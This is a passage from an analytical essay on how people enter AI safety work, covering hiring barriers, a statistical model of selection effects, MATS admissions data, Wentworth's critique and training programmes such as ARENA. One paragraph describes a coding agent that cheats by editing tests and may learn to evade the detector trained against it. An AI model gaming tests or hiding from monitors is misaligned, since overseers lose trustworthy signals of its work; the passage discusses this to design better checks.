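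Experienced professionals stress a lack of recognition in their own accounts. Nine candidates did not know which signals employers cared about, and three organisations admitted trouble interpreting credentials from outside the field. Five interviewees on the hiring side described questions about values that depended on familiarity with the community, such as which events and programmes a candidate had taken part in and whether they used the right vocabulary. One senior candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. In a comment below the published study, a public health worker with more than 20 years' experience wrote that several people had told her former government staff were too rigid for AI work, though in her experience public health staff often had to act on new problems with too little information.

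Academics outside computer science can face the same difficulty. A behavioural scientist replying to Hobbhahn wrote that colleagues who study human values get excited when they hear that AI should be aligned with those values. When they ask whether people in AI safety would respect their expertise, he has to say probably not.

Contacts matter as well, partly because newcomers have to learn unwritten rules from someone. One interviewee described a system of gates and locks in which outsiders could not tell who held the keys. An interviewee also reported holding back feedback on an organisation's hiring when that organisation was their reference and was in close contact with other possible employers.

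It is harder to tell how much risk context these people lacked. They had usually read a lot, and those rejected for not speaking the field's language may have lacked understanding or may only have expressed the same ideas in unfamiliar terms. BlueDot regards missing context as the main barrier for capable outsiders, but the interviews don't show whether these candidates lacked it, because nobody tested what they knew.

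Hiring is also hard for employers. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and another found that candidates with impressive careers did surprisingly badly in work trials. Most of the professionals came to the interviewers through an earlier article about the same hiring problems, so people with a grievance were probably more likely to take part. The study also mixes people who had found work in the field with people still looking. Seven felt that continuing was no longer sustainable, which is a serious loss if they were good, but the study does not show how good they were.

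*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that fellowships designed for beginners fail mid-career people. It proposes a workshop, then a grant, then help finding a co-founder. That would suit someone who already knows the field but has no employer. It would do less for an engineer who has never thought about AI risk, since someone running their own organisation on a grant has to choose a problem without much supervision.

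### When an engineer can do without the context

However, many engineers may not need the arguments. Anthropic has been willing to hire engineers who did not care about safety, which is consistent with this but doesn't show that the missing context did no harm. Still, much of the work has a clear specification. Someone can make an experiment run ten times faster without any opinion about superintelligence, and everyone who uses the code benefits.

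Problems arise when the specification omits something that only the risk argument would suggest. Suppose a company asks an engineer to stop a coding agent from cheating by editing the tests it is supposed to pass. She builds a detector, penalises the agent in training whenever the detector fires, and sees the rate of detected cheating fall almost to zero. The rate would also fall if the agent had learnt to cheat in ways the detector misses. Someone familiar with the arguments about deceptive models would keep a second detector out of training and use it only to check for remaining cheating.

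The engineer doesn't need to have read those arguments if her team lead has, because the lead can include the second detector in the task. So how much context a person needs depends largely on who chooses the question. An engineer with a strong lead may need very little at first and more as she begins to design her own experiments. A professor starting a grant-funded safety project needs it immediately, and the kind of outreach Hobbhahn and Gates recommend is unlikely to have supplied it.

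Researchers without the context can still produce work that others use. In his conversations, Hobbhahn learnt of a rich academic literature on interpretability and robustness, and he thought people in AI safety sometimes reinvented existing work. The papers were often not quite what he needed, though some were exactly right. They could be useful even if their authors did not care about advanced AI, but someone who did care had to find them and work out how to use them.

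## How selection alone can produce opposite gaps

Even if reading groups, bootcamps and employers taught nobody anything, the two routes could still bring in people with opposite gaps, because each picks people from a larger pool for a different quality. Such a difference is called a *selection effect*, and a simple model shows how large it could be.

### Two routes that each select on one trait

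In this model, everyone who might enter the field has a score C for risk context and a score E for engineering skill. Each score follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a score of 1 is higher than about 84% of people's scores and a score of 2 is higher than about 98%. The correlation between the scores is r, and at r = 0 one score gives no information about the other. A modest positive value such as 0.3 seems plausible, since able and diligent people tend to do better at both, but nobody has measured the correlation.

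Suppose the community route takes the 5% of people with the highest C and ignores E. The cut-off is then 1.645. On a bell curve, the average score above a cut-off is the height of the curve there divided by the share of people above it, so these entrants average 0.1031 / 0.05 = 2.06 on context. Someone's expected E is r times their C, so with r = 0.3 they average 0.3 × 2.06 = 0.62 on engineering. If the outreach route takes the top 5% on E, its entrants average 2.06 on engineering and 0.62 on context.

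The groups therefore differ by 1.44 standard deviations on each trait, in opposite directions, before they receive any training. Only about 7% of community entrants are better at building than the average outreach entrant. Someone comparing the two groups might well blame this difference on reading groups neglecting code.

Still, neither group is weak compared with the pool, since a score of 0.62 beats about 73% of people. The gap equals 2.06 × (1 − r), so it is smaller when the traits are more closely correlated. At r = 0.5, for example, it is 1.03.

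### One programme that selects on the sum

A fellowship usually wants both qualities and may let strength in one make up for weakness in the other. Suppose it admits the top 5% of applicants by C + E. That rate is realistic, since MATS (2026) made about 120 offers to about 2,200 applicants for its summer programme.

The correlation among the people it admits follows from the sum S = C + E and the difference D = C − E:

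1. Among all applicants, S has variance 2(1 + r) and D has variance 2(1 − r). The two are uncorrelated, and for bell-curve scores that makes them independent. Selecting on S therefore leaves D unchanged.

2. Selection shrinks the variance of S to a fraction q of its old value. For a 5% cut, q = 1 − 2.063 × (2.063 − 1.645) = 0.138.

3. The covariance of C and E is a quarter of (variance of S − variance of D), and the variance of each trait is a quarter of (variance of S + variance of D). Dividing one by the other gives the correlation among those admitted:

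[(1 + r)q − (1 − r)] / [(1 + r)q + (1 − r)]

With r = 0 this is −0.862 / 1.138 = −0.76. With r = 0.5 it is (0.207 − 0.5) / (0.207 + 0.5) = −0.41. So two traits that are uncorrelated, or even positively correlated, among applicants can trade off sharply among fellows. *Instrumental Variables with Treatment-Induced Selection* (2020) gives the general formula for any number of traits and any weights. The formula goes back to a 1965 result by Tallis.

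| Share admitted | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | −0.11 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| 50% | −0.47 | −0.19 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| 20% | −0.64 | −0.42 | −0.21 | 0.11 |
| 5% | −0.76 | −0.59 | −0.41 | −0.12 |

This is a form of Berkson's paradox. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, simulated 1,000 medical school applicants whose test scores and school grades were unrelated. When they admitted the top 20% on the sum of the two, the correlation among admitted students was −0.71. The formula gives −0.64, and a single sample of 200 admitted students could easily differ by that much. The effect also appears with closely related traits. Downey (2021) notes that scores on the maths and verbal parts of the SAT, an American university entrance test, correlate at about 0.7 overall but negatively among students at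 an elite university.

Selection leaves D unchanged, so the two scores of people in such a fellowship are no further apart than those of applicants in general. But it removes almost everyone who is weak at both traits. With r = 0, the average fellow's weaker trait is 0.89 standard deviations above the applicant average, and only 5% of fellows fall below that average on their weaker trait. A mentor could therefore be right that the best coders in the cohort know the least about AI risk, but wrong to think that they know little about it.

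The trade-off is even sharper in a programme that loses its strongest applicants to a more prestigious one. Downey's *Berkson Goes to College* describes a college that admits students with a total score of at least 1220 but loses most of those above 1320. Its students' maths and verbal scores correlate at about −0.8. In the two-trait model, if a fellowship gets the next 5% of applicants after a rival has taken the top 5%, the traits would correlate at −0.94 among its fellows, even with r = 0.5 among applicants. Real selectors are less precise, but the most lopsided-looking cohorts may be in the second tier of programmes.

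### Why the admission rule matters

The trade-off comes from letting one trait make up for the other. Suppose a programme instead requires at least 0.76 on C and on E separately. About 22.4% of people pass each test, so with r = 0 about 5% pass both. Someone's C then doesn't affect whether they pass the engineering test, so the correlation among those admitted is still 0. If r is positive, separate minimums shrink the correlation but cannot make it negative.

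*The Directions of Selection Bias* (2016) gives the general rule for how selection affects the association between two traits that people either have or lack. If having one trait multiplies the chance of admission by the same factor whether or not a person has the other, selection doesn't distort the association. If having both multiplies the chance by more than the product of the factors for each trait alone, selection creates a positive association, as in Berkson's example of pairs of diseases among hospital patients.

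People who pass separate minimums on both traits average 1.34 on each, while people admitted on the sum average 1.46, so the sum is better for a programme that cares only about the total. During the Second World War, psychologists choosing aircrew for the US Army Air Forces faced the same choice. Thorndike (1947) explains in *Problems and Techniques* that minimums make sense when most people below a certain level fail and few above it do. The Air Forces found no such level, as training failures rose steadily as scores fell, so they used a weighted sum.

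Alignment research may require a minimum level of engineering skill, because someone who cannot debug a training run will struggle however well she knows the arguments. This would justify setting a low minimum for engineering and judging applicants who meet it by the sum of their skills. Such a mixed rule brings back much of the trade-off between skills among those selected. Huber, Cohen and Staub point this out for university admissions in *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests*. In their simulations, a minimum score avoids the trade-off only if the people making the final decision can't see how far above it each applicant is. Otherwise, they tend to forgive other weaknesses in applicants who are far above it.

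### Why a useful trait can look useless among fellows

Selection also makes it harder to find out which traits matter. If r = 0 and performance in the fellowship is C + E plus random noise with a variance of 2, then performance has a variance of 4, and each trait correlates 1 / √4 = 0.5 with it among all applicants. Among applicants in the top 5% on C + E, C has a variance of 0.569, performance has a variance of 2.276, and their covariance is 0.138. The correlation between C and performance therefore falls to 0.138 / √(0.569 × 2.276) = 0.12.

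Part of the fall in correlation comes from *range restriction*. The people admitted differ less from one another, so the same noise accounts for a larger share of the variation in their performance. The rest comes from the trade-off, because fellows with more context tend to have less engineering skill, which partly cancels the benefit. As before selection, a fellow who scores one point higher on C than another with the same E performs one point better on average. Removing the part of C that E predicts raises the correlation between the remainder and performance to 0.33.

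A study would need about 530 fellows to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.12 at the usual significance level, compared with about 30 unselected applicants for a correlation of 0.5. Few fellowships have had as many as 530 people.

The Air Forces could observe the effect directly because they once sent 1,036 men to pilot training regardless of their test scores. According to Thorndike, the combined score correlated 0.64 with success among all the men, but 0.18 among the 136 who would have met the strict standards used at the end of the war. The correlation for a coordination test fell from 0.40 to −0.03. The figures for the 136 are imprecise because the group is small, but anyone who had looked only at those men would have rejected a useful test.

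Huber and colleagues argue that if selectors rewarded a trait that did not help, it should correlate negatively with performance among the people they admitted, since those who got in because of it would be weaker elsewhere. In the two-trait model, if performance depended only on engineering, and the two had a correlation of 0.5 among applicants, context would correlate about −0.30 with performance among fellows. A correlation near zero is therefore some evidence that the trait helps. This argument works only if the selectors gave the trait real weight and their other criteria were useful, and a small cohort isn't enough to distinguish 0 from −0.2. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that coding scores predicted admission but not mentors' ratings, which could mean that the test is useless or that it is about as useful as the other criteria.

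Statisticians can correct for selection only if the programme has kept the right records. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend a method that uses the spread of scores among all applicants and the total score the programme used to select people. In their simulations, it recovered the true correlation almost exactly, while a simpler formula that ignored the second trait gave a value about 0.10 too low at a 20% cut. Huber and colleagues wrote that they knew of no technique that corrects for selection on several traits. The two papers probably differ because of the records available, since nobody can reconstruct the total if reviewers formed an overall impression and wrote down only yes or no.

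Thorndike warned that even with good records, the meaning of success may change in a selected group. When the Air Forces sent only abler men into training but instructors still had to fail a fixed share, things other than flying ability seemed to decide who failed. Similarly, mentors of a cohort of strong fellows might end up separating them by confidence or likeability.

### Selection, teaching and display

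An observed gap can arise because a route selected people who already had it. The route may also have created the gap by teaching one thing and neglecting another, perhaps taking up time in which people would have learnt to build. Or the people may not differ much but choose to show different things. For example, an engineer who has read a great deal about AI risk may never mention it to a recruiter who asks about running code on many machines.

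Applicants have good reasons to adjust how they present themselves. MATS tells them that its strongest candidates "demonstrate clear mission alignment", and it scores their ranking of AI risks against a preferred order. A well-prepared applicant can work out what to write. Tests of skill are harder to prepare for. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes a coding test and a test of research taste, each about an hour and a half long, and calls neither particularly "prep-able". If a gap is large in essays and interviews but small on tests like these, much of it probably comes from how applicants present themselves.

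A hiring manager who meets people at the end of a fellowship would see the same gap under all three explanations. Telling them apart requires measuring both traits in every applicant before any teaching, and again in the same people afterwards. If selection explains the whole gap, the people admitted will already show it in full on the first day, and it will be smaller or absent among applicants as a whole. If teaching explains it, the gap will appear or grow during the programme. The first measurement should not be the admission test, because some people got in through a lucky score and would do worse on any second test, making the programme look harmful.

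MATS found that applicants who return a year later do better than first-time applicants. The returning applicants may have learnt something in between, or selection may explain the difference because the weaker ones gave up. MATS says that it would have to track each person's earlier application and its result to tell which.

A *near-miss comparison* compares people a programme barely admitted with people it barely rejected. The two groups should be almost alike at the start, so a later difference in their skills is probably due to the programme. The method shows little about the strongest applicants, who were well above the cutoff, and it works only if the rejected people also take the second test.

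To measure display, a programme could give the same questions twice, once as part of the application and once anonymously with nothing at stake.

### Where the model is too simple

The model draws recruits for both routes from one pool. But people who come through outreach are often further along in their careers, so the real gap in building could be larger than 1.44 standard deviations.

Correcting other simplifications makes the gap smaller. No route can observe C or E directly. If a route's measure correlates only 0.5 with the trait it selects for, its entrants average 1.03 on that trait and 0.31 on the other, which halves the gap. Yale's interview scores did not predict involvement at all, so the filters on the community route may be even noisier.

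Much of the selection also happens before anyone reads an application. *Construct-level predictive validity of educational attainment and intellectual aptitude tests* points out that medical school applicants have already selected themselves from a wider population, and that selectors know little about this stage and have little control over it. In a discussion of *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, the organisers similarly noted that their applicants had already filled in a form, done some reading and turned up for an interview. A 5% cut may therefore be stricter than a reading group's own selection but more lenient than the selection along the whole path from the general population into the field.

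The model also treats risk context as a fixed trait that counts the same at every level. People can learn the basic arguments about AI risk faster than they can learn engineering, so a gap in context produced by selection may close sooner than a gap in skill. Performance may also not be the sum of the two traits. If a project fails unless the researcher is competent at both, a fellow who scores 2 on each is far more useful than one who scores 4 and 0, but a programme that adds the scores would rank them equally.

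## What selective fellowships choose

The fullest public record of how a selective fellowship chooses people comes from MATS. Its analysis, dated 10 May 2026, compares applicants' scores over several cohorts with mentors' choices and with the ratings mentors later gave the fellows. The analysis is unsigned but appears to be internal work, since it relies on anonymised applications and ratings only MATS would hold. Stray references to a settings file for an AI coding assistant suggest that an AI wrote much of it.

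Outsiders can confirm very little of the analysis. An archived copy of MATS's website mentions the autumn 2026 cohort for which the analysis makes recommendations, and Kidd, who co-directs MATS, mentions in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies* the coding-test scores it collects from applicants, but neither source confirms the results. The commentary also contradicts its tables in several places, and the tables are more trustworthy there.

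### From 2,203 applicants to 126 offers

The summer 2026 round, MATS's tenth, had three stages. An AI model first screened out people who clearly fell short. It then graded the remaining applicants' materials against written criteria. Those who scored well applied to particular mentors, who tested or interviewed some of them and listed the ones they wanted in order. The counts come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

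| Step | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a test, interview or similar interest from a mentor | 519 | 23.6% |
| Shortlisted by at least one mentor | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

According to MATS's summary, about 600 applicants reached the mentors. That figure probably refers to applicants for empirical research, 638 of whom reached them. Nearly two-thirds of all applicants dropped out before any mentor considered them.

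MATS's 5.7% acceptance rate is slightly higher than the previous summer's 4.3%, so its long fall may have stopped. The rate is a poor measure of quality because it falls whenever more weak applicants apply.

For empirical research, the second stage produces a single score:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution is 50% machine-learning engineering, 30% software engineering and 20% mathematics, so engineering makes up 28% of the total. MATS also multiplies research skills by 1.0 if an applicant's experience directly matches the work they applied for, by 0.85 if it is adjacent and by 0.60 if it is distant. On the 0-to-4 scale, a physicist with the top grade for research in a distant field would therefore get 1.2 points for it instead of 2.0, and would need more than two extra grades in technical execution to make up the difference.

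The AUC, a common measure of how well a score predicts an outcome, is the chance that a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC for being shortlisted of 0.82 among all empirical applicants and 0.68 among those who reached the mentors. The first figure overstates how well the score predicts shortlisting, because MATS used the score to decide which applicants the mentors would see.

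MATS chose the weights by judgement. In MATS's *Are the composite weights right?*, the weights that best fit the mentors' choices were 0.57 for research skills, 0.23 for mathematics, 0.15 for software engineering, 0.05 for soft skills and zero for machine-learning engineering. The zero is weak evidence that mentors don't want machine-learning engineers, because the fit used only 480 applicants, of whom mentors had shortlisted 65, and the skills overlap. The choice of weights made little difference to the AUC, which was 0.67 with MATS's own weights, 0.68 with equal weights and 0.71 with the fitted weights.

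Mentors also look for different skills. Those who study models' internal workings value mathematics and research skills most, while those who work on overseeing and containing models that might misbehave favour software engineering and soft skills.

MATS tried adding other information to the score. The most useful addition was the first part of a research taste test, which about 390 applicants took. According to MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, it raised the AUC by 0.05, though the 95% confidence interval barely included zero. The coding test added 0.01.

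### Where risk context enters

The empirical score gives no weight to risk context. Kidd's earlier description of the ideal applicant included an understanding of alignment research equivalent to completing AGI Safety Fundamentals, and a strong motivation to reduce catastrophic risk. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* reports that central reviewers for the ninth cohort still graded "AI safety motivation" alongside research independence, publication record and technical execution.

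In 2026 MATS collected this information separately, in the first stage. Applicants ranked AI risks, and MATS scored from 0 to 100 how closely each ranking matched its own. They also ticked the kinds of AI safety activity they had taken part in, and said how long they had been involved. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* gives these AUCs for being shortlisted:

| Measure | All applicants | Empirical applicants who reached the mentors |
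|---|---|---|
| Agreement with MATS's ranking of risks | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Length of involvement | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Number of kinds of activity | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Mentors shortlisted 3.8% of the fifth of applicants whose risk rankings agreed least with MATS's, and 15.1% of the fifth whose rankings agreed most. MATS attributes most of this difference to the earlier stages, but agreement predicted selection only slightly less well among applicants who had reached the mentors. In that group, it predicted the mentors' choices about as well as the coding test did (AUC 0.61 for each).

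Mentors seem to pick people with more risk context even though the score ignores it. They may value it directly, or careful readers may do well on the ranking question and also be good at other things. When MATS added the ranking to the score, the AUC rose by 0.03, which could be chance. The tenth cohort had no ratings yet when MATS did the analysis, so nobody knows whether the ranking predicts good research.

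The activity count probably did so badly because a weekend course added as much to it as a year of research. A fault in the form also swapped the follow-up questions about courses and research programmes, so MATS could not reliably examine which courses or programmes people had taken.

Context may also help applicants through their referees. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that mentors shortlisted 19.6% of applicants who had a referee from an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of other applicants. Applicants usually need to have worked with someone in the field to get such a reference.

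Fellows' referees also allow a rough comparison of the two routes, because fellows with a referee at a safety organisation more often came through the community, and those with a referee in academic machine learning more often trained in that field first. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* reports that, in the ninth cohort, mentors rated the 32 fellows with a safety referee 7.65 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.31 for the rest. The 40 with a referee in academic machine learning averaged 7.18, compared with 7.67 for the rest.

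These figures don't suggest that people with community ties do worse, but they are weak evidence. In groups of this size, a gap of about half a point would arise by chance roughly one time in twenty, and MATS compared seven kinds of referee. Some fellows had referees of both kinds. Once MATS accounted for the central reviewers' grades, knowing that a fellow had a safety referee did not improve the prediction.

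### What the coding test predicts

The seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts took the same general programming test, made by CodeSignal. Scores predicted who got in (AUCs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78) but not the ratings mentors gave fellows during the programme (rank correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02).

MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* also gives the correlation with each of the four qualities mentors rated. The last two columns below combine the cohorts, giving more weight to larger ones.

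| Quality rated | Seventh (57 fellows) | Eighth (70) | Ninth (71) | Combined | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain skill | −0.06 | −0.12 | +0.08 | −0.03 | 0.67 |
| Research execution | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.35 |
| AI safety knowledge | −0.18 | −0.33 | +0.05 | −0.15 | 0.03 |
| Mission alignment | −0.29 | −0.33 | −0.14 | −0.25 | below 0.001 |

The correlations with safety knowledge are fragile. The −0.33 among 70 people has a p-value of 0.005, but the table contains twelve correlations, and correcting for that raises the p-value to about 0.06. The −0.18 (p = 0.18) and the +0.05 (p = 0.68) could easily be due to chance. The combined correlation depends on the eighth cohort and is only −0.05 without it.

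MATS calls the correlations between coding test scores and the separate qualities small and inconsistent. But the correlation with mission alignment, a rating of how committed a fellow is to the field's aims, is negative in all three cohorts and remains at −0.21 without the eighth cohort. The effect is still small. A fellow who scored one standard deviation above the cohort's average on the coding test would get a mission rating about a third of a point lower on a ten-point scale.

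Range restriction weakens a correlation but can't by itself turn it negative. It could help explain why the test was almost unrelated to the two ratings of skill. A ceiling in the test could also help explain this, since Kidd reports that many applicants get the maximum score and can't be ranked by it.

A trade-off created by admission could produce the negative correlations. In the selection model described earlier, context and engineering have a correlation of 0.3 among applicants, and admitting the top 5% on their sum changes it to −0.59 among fellows. The coding test and the mentor's rating are imperfect measures of these qualities. If each correlated 0.6 with the quality it is meant to measure, the observed correlation would be −0.59 × 0.6 × 0.6 = −0.21. That is close to the actual results, though a different guess about the measurement error would give a different number.

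Strong coders may instead already care less about the mission when they apply, as the two-gap hypothesis would predict for people who come through outreach. MATS could check this, because more than 900 applicants to its ninth cohort took the coding test and central reviewers had graded applicants' motivation. If the two scores are negatively related among applicants as well as fellows, admission doesn't fully explain the relationship.

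The test also looks less useful than MATS's other criteria. Its combined correlation with the overall rating is −0.09 (95% interval −0.23 to 0.05). The whole interval is below the 0.12 that the selection model gives for a trait as useful as the other criteria.

MATS recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight, although an applicant's account of the autumn 2026 round still describes one. A low minimum score might be worthwhile even if differences above it mean nothing. The ratings cover only people who got in, so they can't show how badly the people the test kept out would have done.

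### One overall impression or two

Mentors score fellows on four qualities, but the scores tend to rise and fall together. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single factor explained 60% to 69% of the variation in the four ratings in each of four cohorts. If the ratings were unrelated, the best single factor would explain about 25%. These figures imply that the average correlation between two ratings is roughly 0.5 to 0.6.

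MATS attributes this to a *halo effect*, in which a mentor's overall impression of a fellow affects every score. But good researchers may be good at several things, and some mentors may score generously on everything. MATS has nearly as many mentors as fellows, so most mentors rate only one or two people, and it is hard to tell a generous mentor from a strong fellow.

The four ratings don't quite form a single scale, either. If they reflected only one factor, the remaining variation would divide about evenly among the other three. In the ninth cohort, those three explained 21%, 6% and 4% of the total variation. The second factor explained 21% to 23% in every cohort, although MATS dismisses it in its commentary as 10% to 15%. A second factor this large, with all four ratings contributing about equally to the main factor, arises when the ratings form two pairs. In the ninth cohort, the correlation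 would be about 0.8 within each pair and 0.5 between pairs.

The natural guess is that domain skill pairs with research execution, and safety knowledge with mission alignment. The coding test fits this guess, since its correlations with the two ratings in each pair were mostly similar. If the guess is right, mentors only partly distinguish what a fellow can do from what the fellow understands and cares about.

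The positive correlation between the pairs also matters for the two-gap hypothesis, because a trade-off created by admission should make it negative. Mentors' overall impressions could be hiding such a trade-off. The coding test, which gave the weak negative correlations, is less affected by those impressions because a computer scores it. Mentors' scores are therefore not a good way to tell whether a cohort is lopsided.

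Mentors' ratings are also a poor measure of whether cohorts are improving. Kidd has said that the ratings rose consistently, but MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives averages of 7.20, 7.34, 7.16 and 7.52 for the sixth to ninth cohorts. Mentors may judge fellows against what they have come to expect, much as Air Force instructors kept failing the same share of trainees even as the trainees got better. If so, later cohorts could be better even though their ratings are flat.

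### How little applications reveal

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined all its application data to predict the overall rating. According to the commentary, this explained less than 25% of the variation, but the table lists 8% for the seventh cohort, 34% for the eighth and 26% for the ninth.

The higher figures are inflated because the two later models seem to have used nine predictors on only 67 and 55 fellows. Nine columns of random numbers would explain about 14% and 17% of the variation in groups that size. After the usual adjustment for this, the applications explain about 24% in the eighth cohort, 12% in the ninth and nothing in the seventh. The four central review grades alone explain about 12% in both later cohorts.

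Other fields have the same difficulty. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues studied programmes that combine a medical degree with a research doctorate and found that no applicant measure predicted performance in the programme, even when they compared only the top and bottom fifths.

Some of this failure is unavoidable, because selection has already removed most of the weak applicants, the ratings are noisy, and a fellow's results depend on the project and the mentor. MATS concludes that it can identify people who are unlikely to succeed, but that fine distinctions near the top are largely guesswork. So the 126 people with offers and the 63 on the waiting list probably differ little, which would make the two groups good candidates for a near-miss comparison.

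In MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery*, the reviewers' grade for publication record was the most consistent predictor. It helped predict both mentors' ratings and whether fellows published afterwards.

### Wentworth's objection

According to the two-gap hypothesis, newcomers need more engineering practice or more reading. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment theorist John Wentworth argues that the problem is instead that the field favours people who make easy progress on tractable questions. He compares them to the man in the old joke who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

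He imagines two computer science graduates who join a fellowship. One takes up eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when the evidence people see is misleading. After some months she understands why the problem is hard, sees that she is making no progress, and moves into governance. The other works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge the answer. He produces small, tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. When this happens across the field, most people end up working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

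Wentworth also thinks newcomers flinch when they glimpse the hard part of a problem and see no way to start. They turn to something easier, and they can always find a justification for it. He blames recruitment through effective altruism clubs, which he says brings in ordinary science undergraduates. In his view, people need roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc to make progress on the hardest problems, mainly because it lets them borrow mathematical tools from other fields. He doubts training can replace years of study. He would recruit physicists and keep them mostly separate from the existing field.

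Kidd replied that the account of recruitment was wrong for MATS, where undergraduates were a minority and student groups came last among the main sources of applicants. His figures are better evidence against the claim about clubs than against the claim about knowledge. Of the 90 fellows in a 2024 cohort, 12 had finished a doctorate and 11 were working on one, so most were well short of Wentworth's standard. The evidence about clubs is also limited, because Kidd counted how applicants had heard of MATS, and a person might join a club years before a colleague recommends the fellowship.

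Kidd also objected that Wentworth was far too sure that work on debate leads nowhere. He argued that people often abandon an approach at the first apparent obstacle, and that nobody had proved that a patchwork of imperfect solutions, improved through testing, could not work. He agreed that proposing solutions and trying to break them on paper was an important skill that more people should learn, and that fellows should not have to write competitive grant applications so early. He wanted some fellows to get longer funding without conditions.

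Wentworth and Kidd also disagreed about ability. Wentworth thought the foundations of the subject drew stronger people, though he said he judged this mainly by how smart people seemed in conversation and in talks. Kidd denied that research on oversight or control was easier, and said that differences in age and programme size confounded the comparison. Wentworth suggested comparing standardised test scores across research areas, but MATS didn't collect them, and many applicants had got full marks on the tests it did use.

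Some commenters on Wentworth's post thought the opposite error was just as common. One pointed out that theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones, so someone who refuses to give up may spend years on an irrelevant question. Another recalled that many academics ignored GPT-2, an early language model, although it was a first step towards far more capable systems. Wentworth accepted that interpretability might be on track to handle the core problems, but only if the field had about ten times as much time as he expected.

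MATS's own figures partly support both sides. The discount for distant experience disadvantages the physicists Wentworth wants, and the reliance on publication records favours people who already produce visible results. On the other hand, mentors shortlisted 10.9% of theory-track applicants and 8.7% of empirical-track applicants, although theory applicants were slightly less likely to get offers (5.2% compared with 6.4%). Weights fitted to mentors' choices also made mathematics count about three times as much as it does in MATS's score.

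The figures can't settle the main disagreement, because tangible progress both raises mentors' ratings and leads to publications. A better test would be to follow people who gave up on hard problems and people who stayed on easier ones, and check years later whose work still mattered. Few people write up their failures, and several commenters thought researchers should do so more often.

One reader of the post, a doctoral student in physics, was worried about AI but didn't know where to start beyond applying to MATS. To the student, that seemed likely to lead to working on problems because they were easier to study, not because they mattered most. Some people advised applying anyway, for the mentors and the overview of the field, but one warned that the programme would use up motivation better spent on the real problem. Under MATS's 2026 score, the student's research record might have counted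 for only 60% of its value.

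## What training programmes teach and whether they change people

A fellowship can produce good researchers by choosing people who were nearly good researchers already. But programmes also teach for weeks or months. If newcomers arrive with opposite gaps, this teaching could close them, provided each programme teaches what its entrants lack and the teaching works.

### Five programmes and the gaps they aim at

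ARENA, BlueDot, ML4Good and MATS are steps on the usual path into the field. TARA, the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, is a part-time course for people who can't leave a job or a family for a month, and it uses ARENA's material. It first ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025.

| Programme | Length | Content | Whom it admits | Gap it mainly aims at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's introductory course | About 30 hours, part-time | Readings and group discussion | People with or without a background in computing | Risk context |
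| ML4Good | 8 or 9 days, residential | General AI safety, with a technical or a governance track | About 20 of 130 to 150 applicants | Both, at an introductory level |
| TARA | 14 Saturdays, plus study during the week | Much of ARENA's material, then a project | 21 of 46 applicants, from students to software engineers | Engineering skill |
| ARENA | 5 weeks, full-time | Machine-learning exercises, then a project | 35 of 571 applicants for the summer 2026 course | Engineering skill |
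| MATS | 10 weeks, full-time | Research under a mentor | About 120 fellows per cohort | Research practice, and through it taste |

Newcomers usually learn why the work matters before they learn how to do it, which suits people from the community route. None of the five programmes looks for strong engineers with no interest in AI risk and teaches them the arguments, although the two-gap hypothesis implies that programmes should do this for people who come through outreach. Engineers can join a BlueDot course, but they have to be curious about AI risk already.

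ARENA assumes that its applicants already care about AI safety. It advertises on the 80,000 Hours job board, in AI safety channels and on its own mailing list, so most applicants know something about the field before they apply. It selects for technical aptitude, especially in Python, and for how likely someone is to work on AI safety rather than general AI development, since the course mainly teaches technical skills, which are useful for both.

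### ARENA's two cohorts of 2026

ARENA 7.0 ran in London from 5 January to 6 February 2026, and ARENA 8.0 from 25 May to 26 June. In an optional first week, participants learn how neural networks work and how to build them in PyTorch, a standard software library. In the second week they build a small language model and reproduce published interpretability results, and in the third they train agents by reinforcement learning. In the fourth week they write evaluations, which are tests of whether a model has a dangerous ability or tendency. They finish with a week-long project.

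A typical day starts with a lecture. Participants then work through exercises in pairs and call over a teaching assistant when they get stuck. An algorithm uses their daily feedback to match partners who will work well together. Reading groups cannot offer this kind of practice because it depends on having someone experienced there to look at the code.

The two cohorts had different backgrounds. Of the 29 participants in ARENA 7.0, seven had worked as software engineers for at least a year, and seven had doctorates or were studying for them. Of the 26 who finished ARENA 8.0, four had that much engineering experience and twelve had doctorates or were studying for them, some in distant fields such as epidemiology and particle physics. Eight of the 26 were already working in AI safety or had come from another fellowship.

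ARENA asked all participants to rate themselves from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert), before the course and on its last day.

| Skill | 7.0 before | 7.0 after | 8.0 before | 8.0 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 6.2 | 8.7 | 5.7 | 8.0 |
| PyTorch | 4.9 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| Interpretability | 3.7 | 7.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
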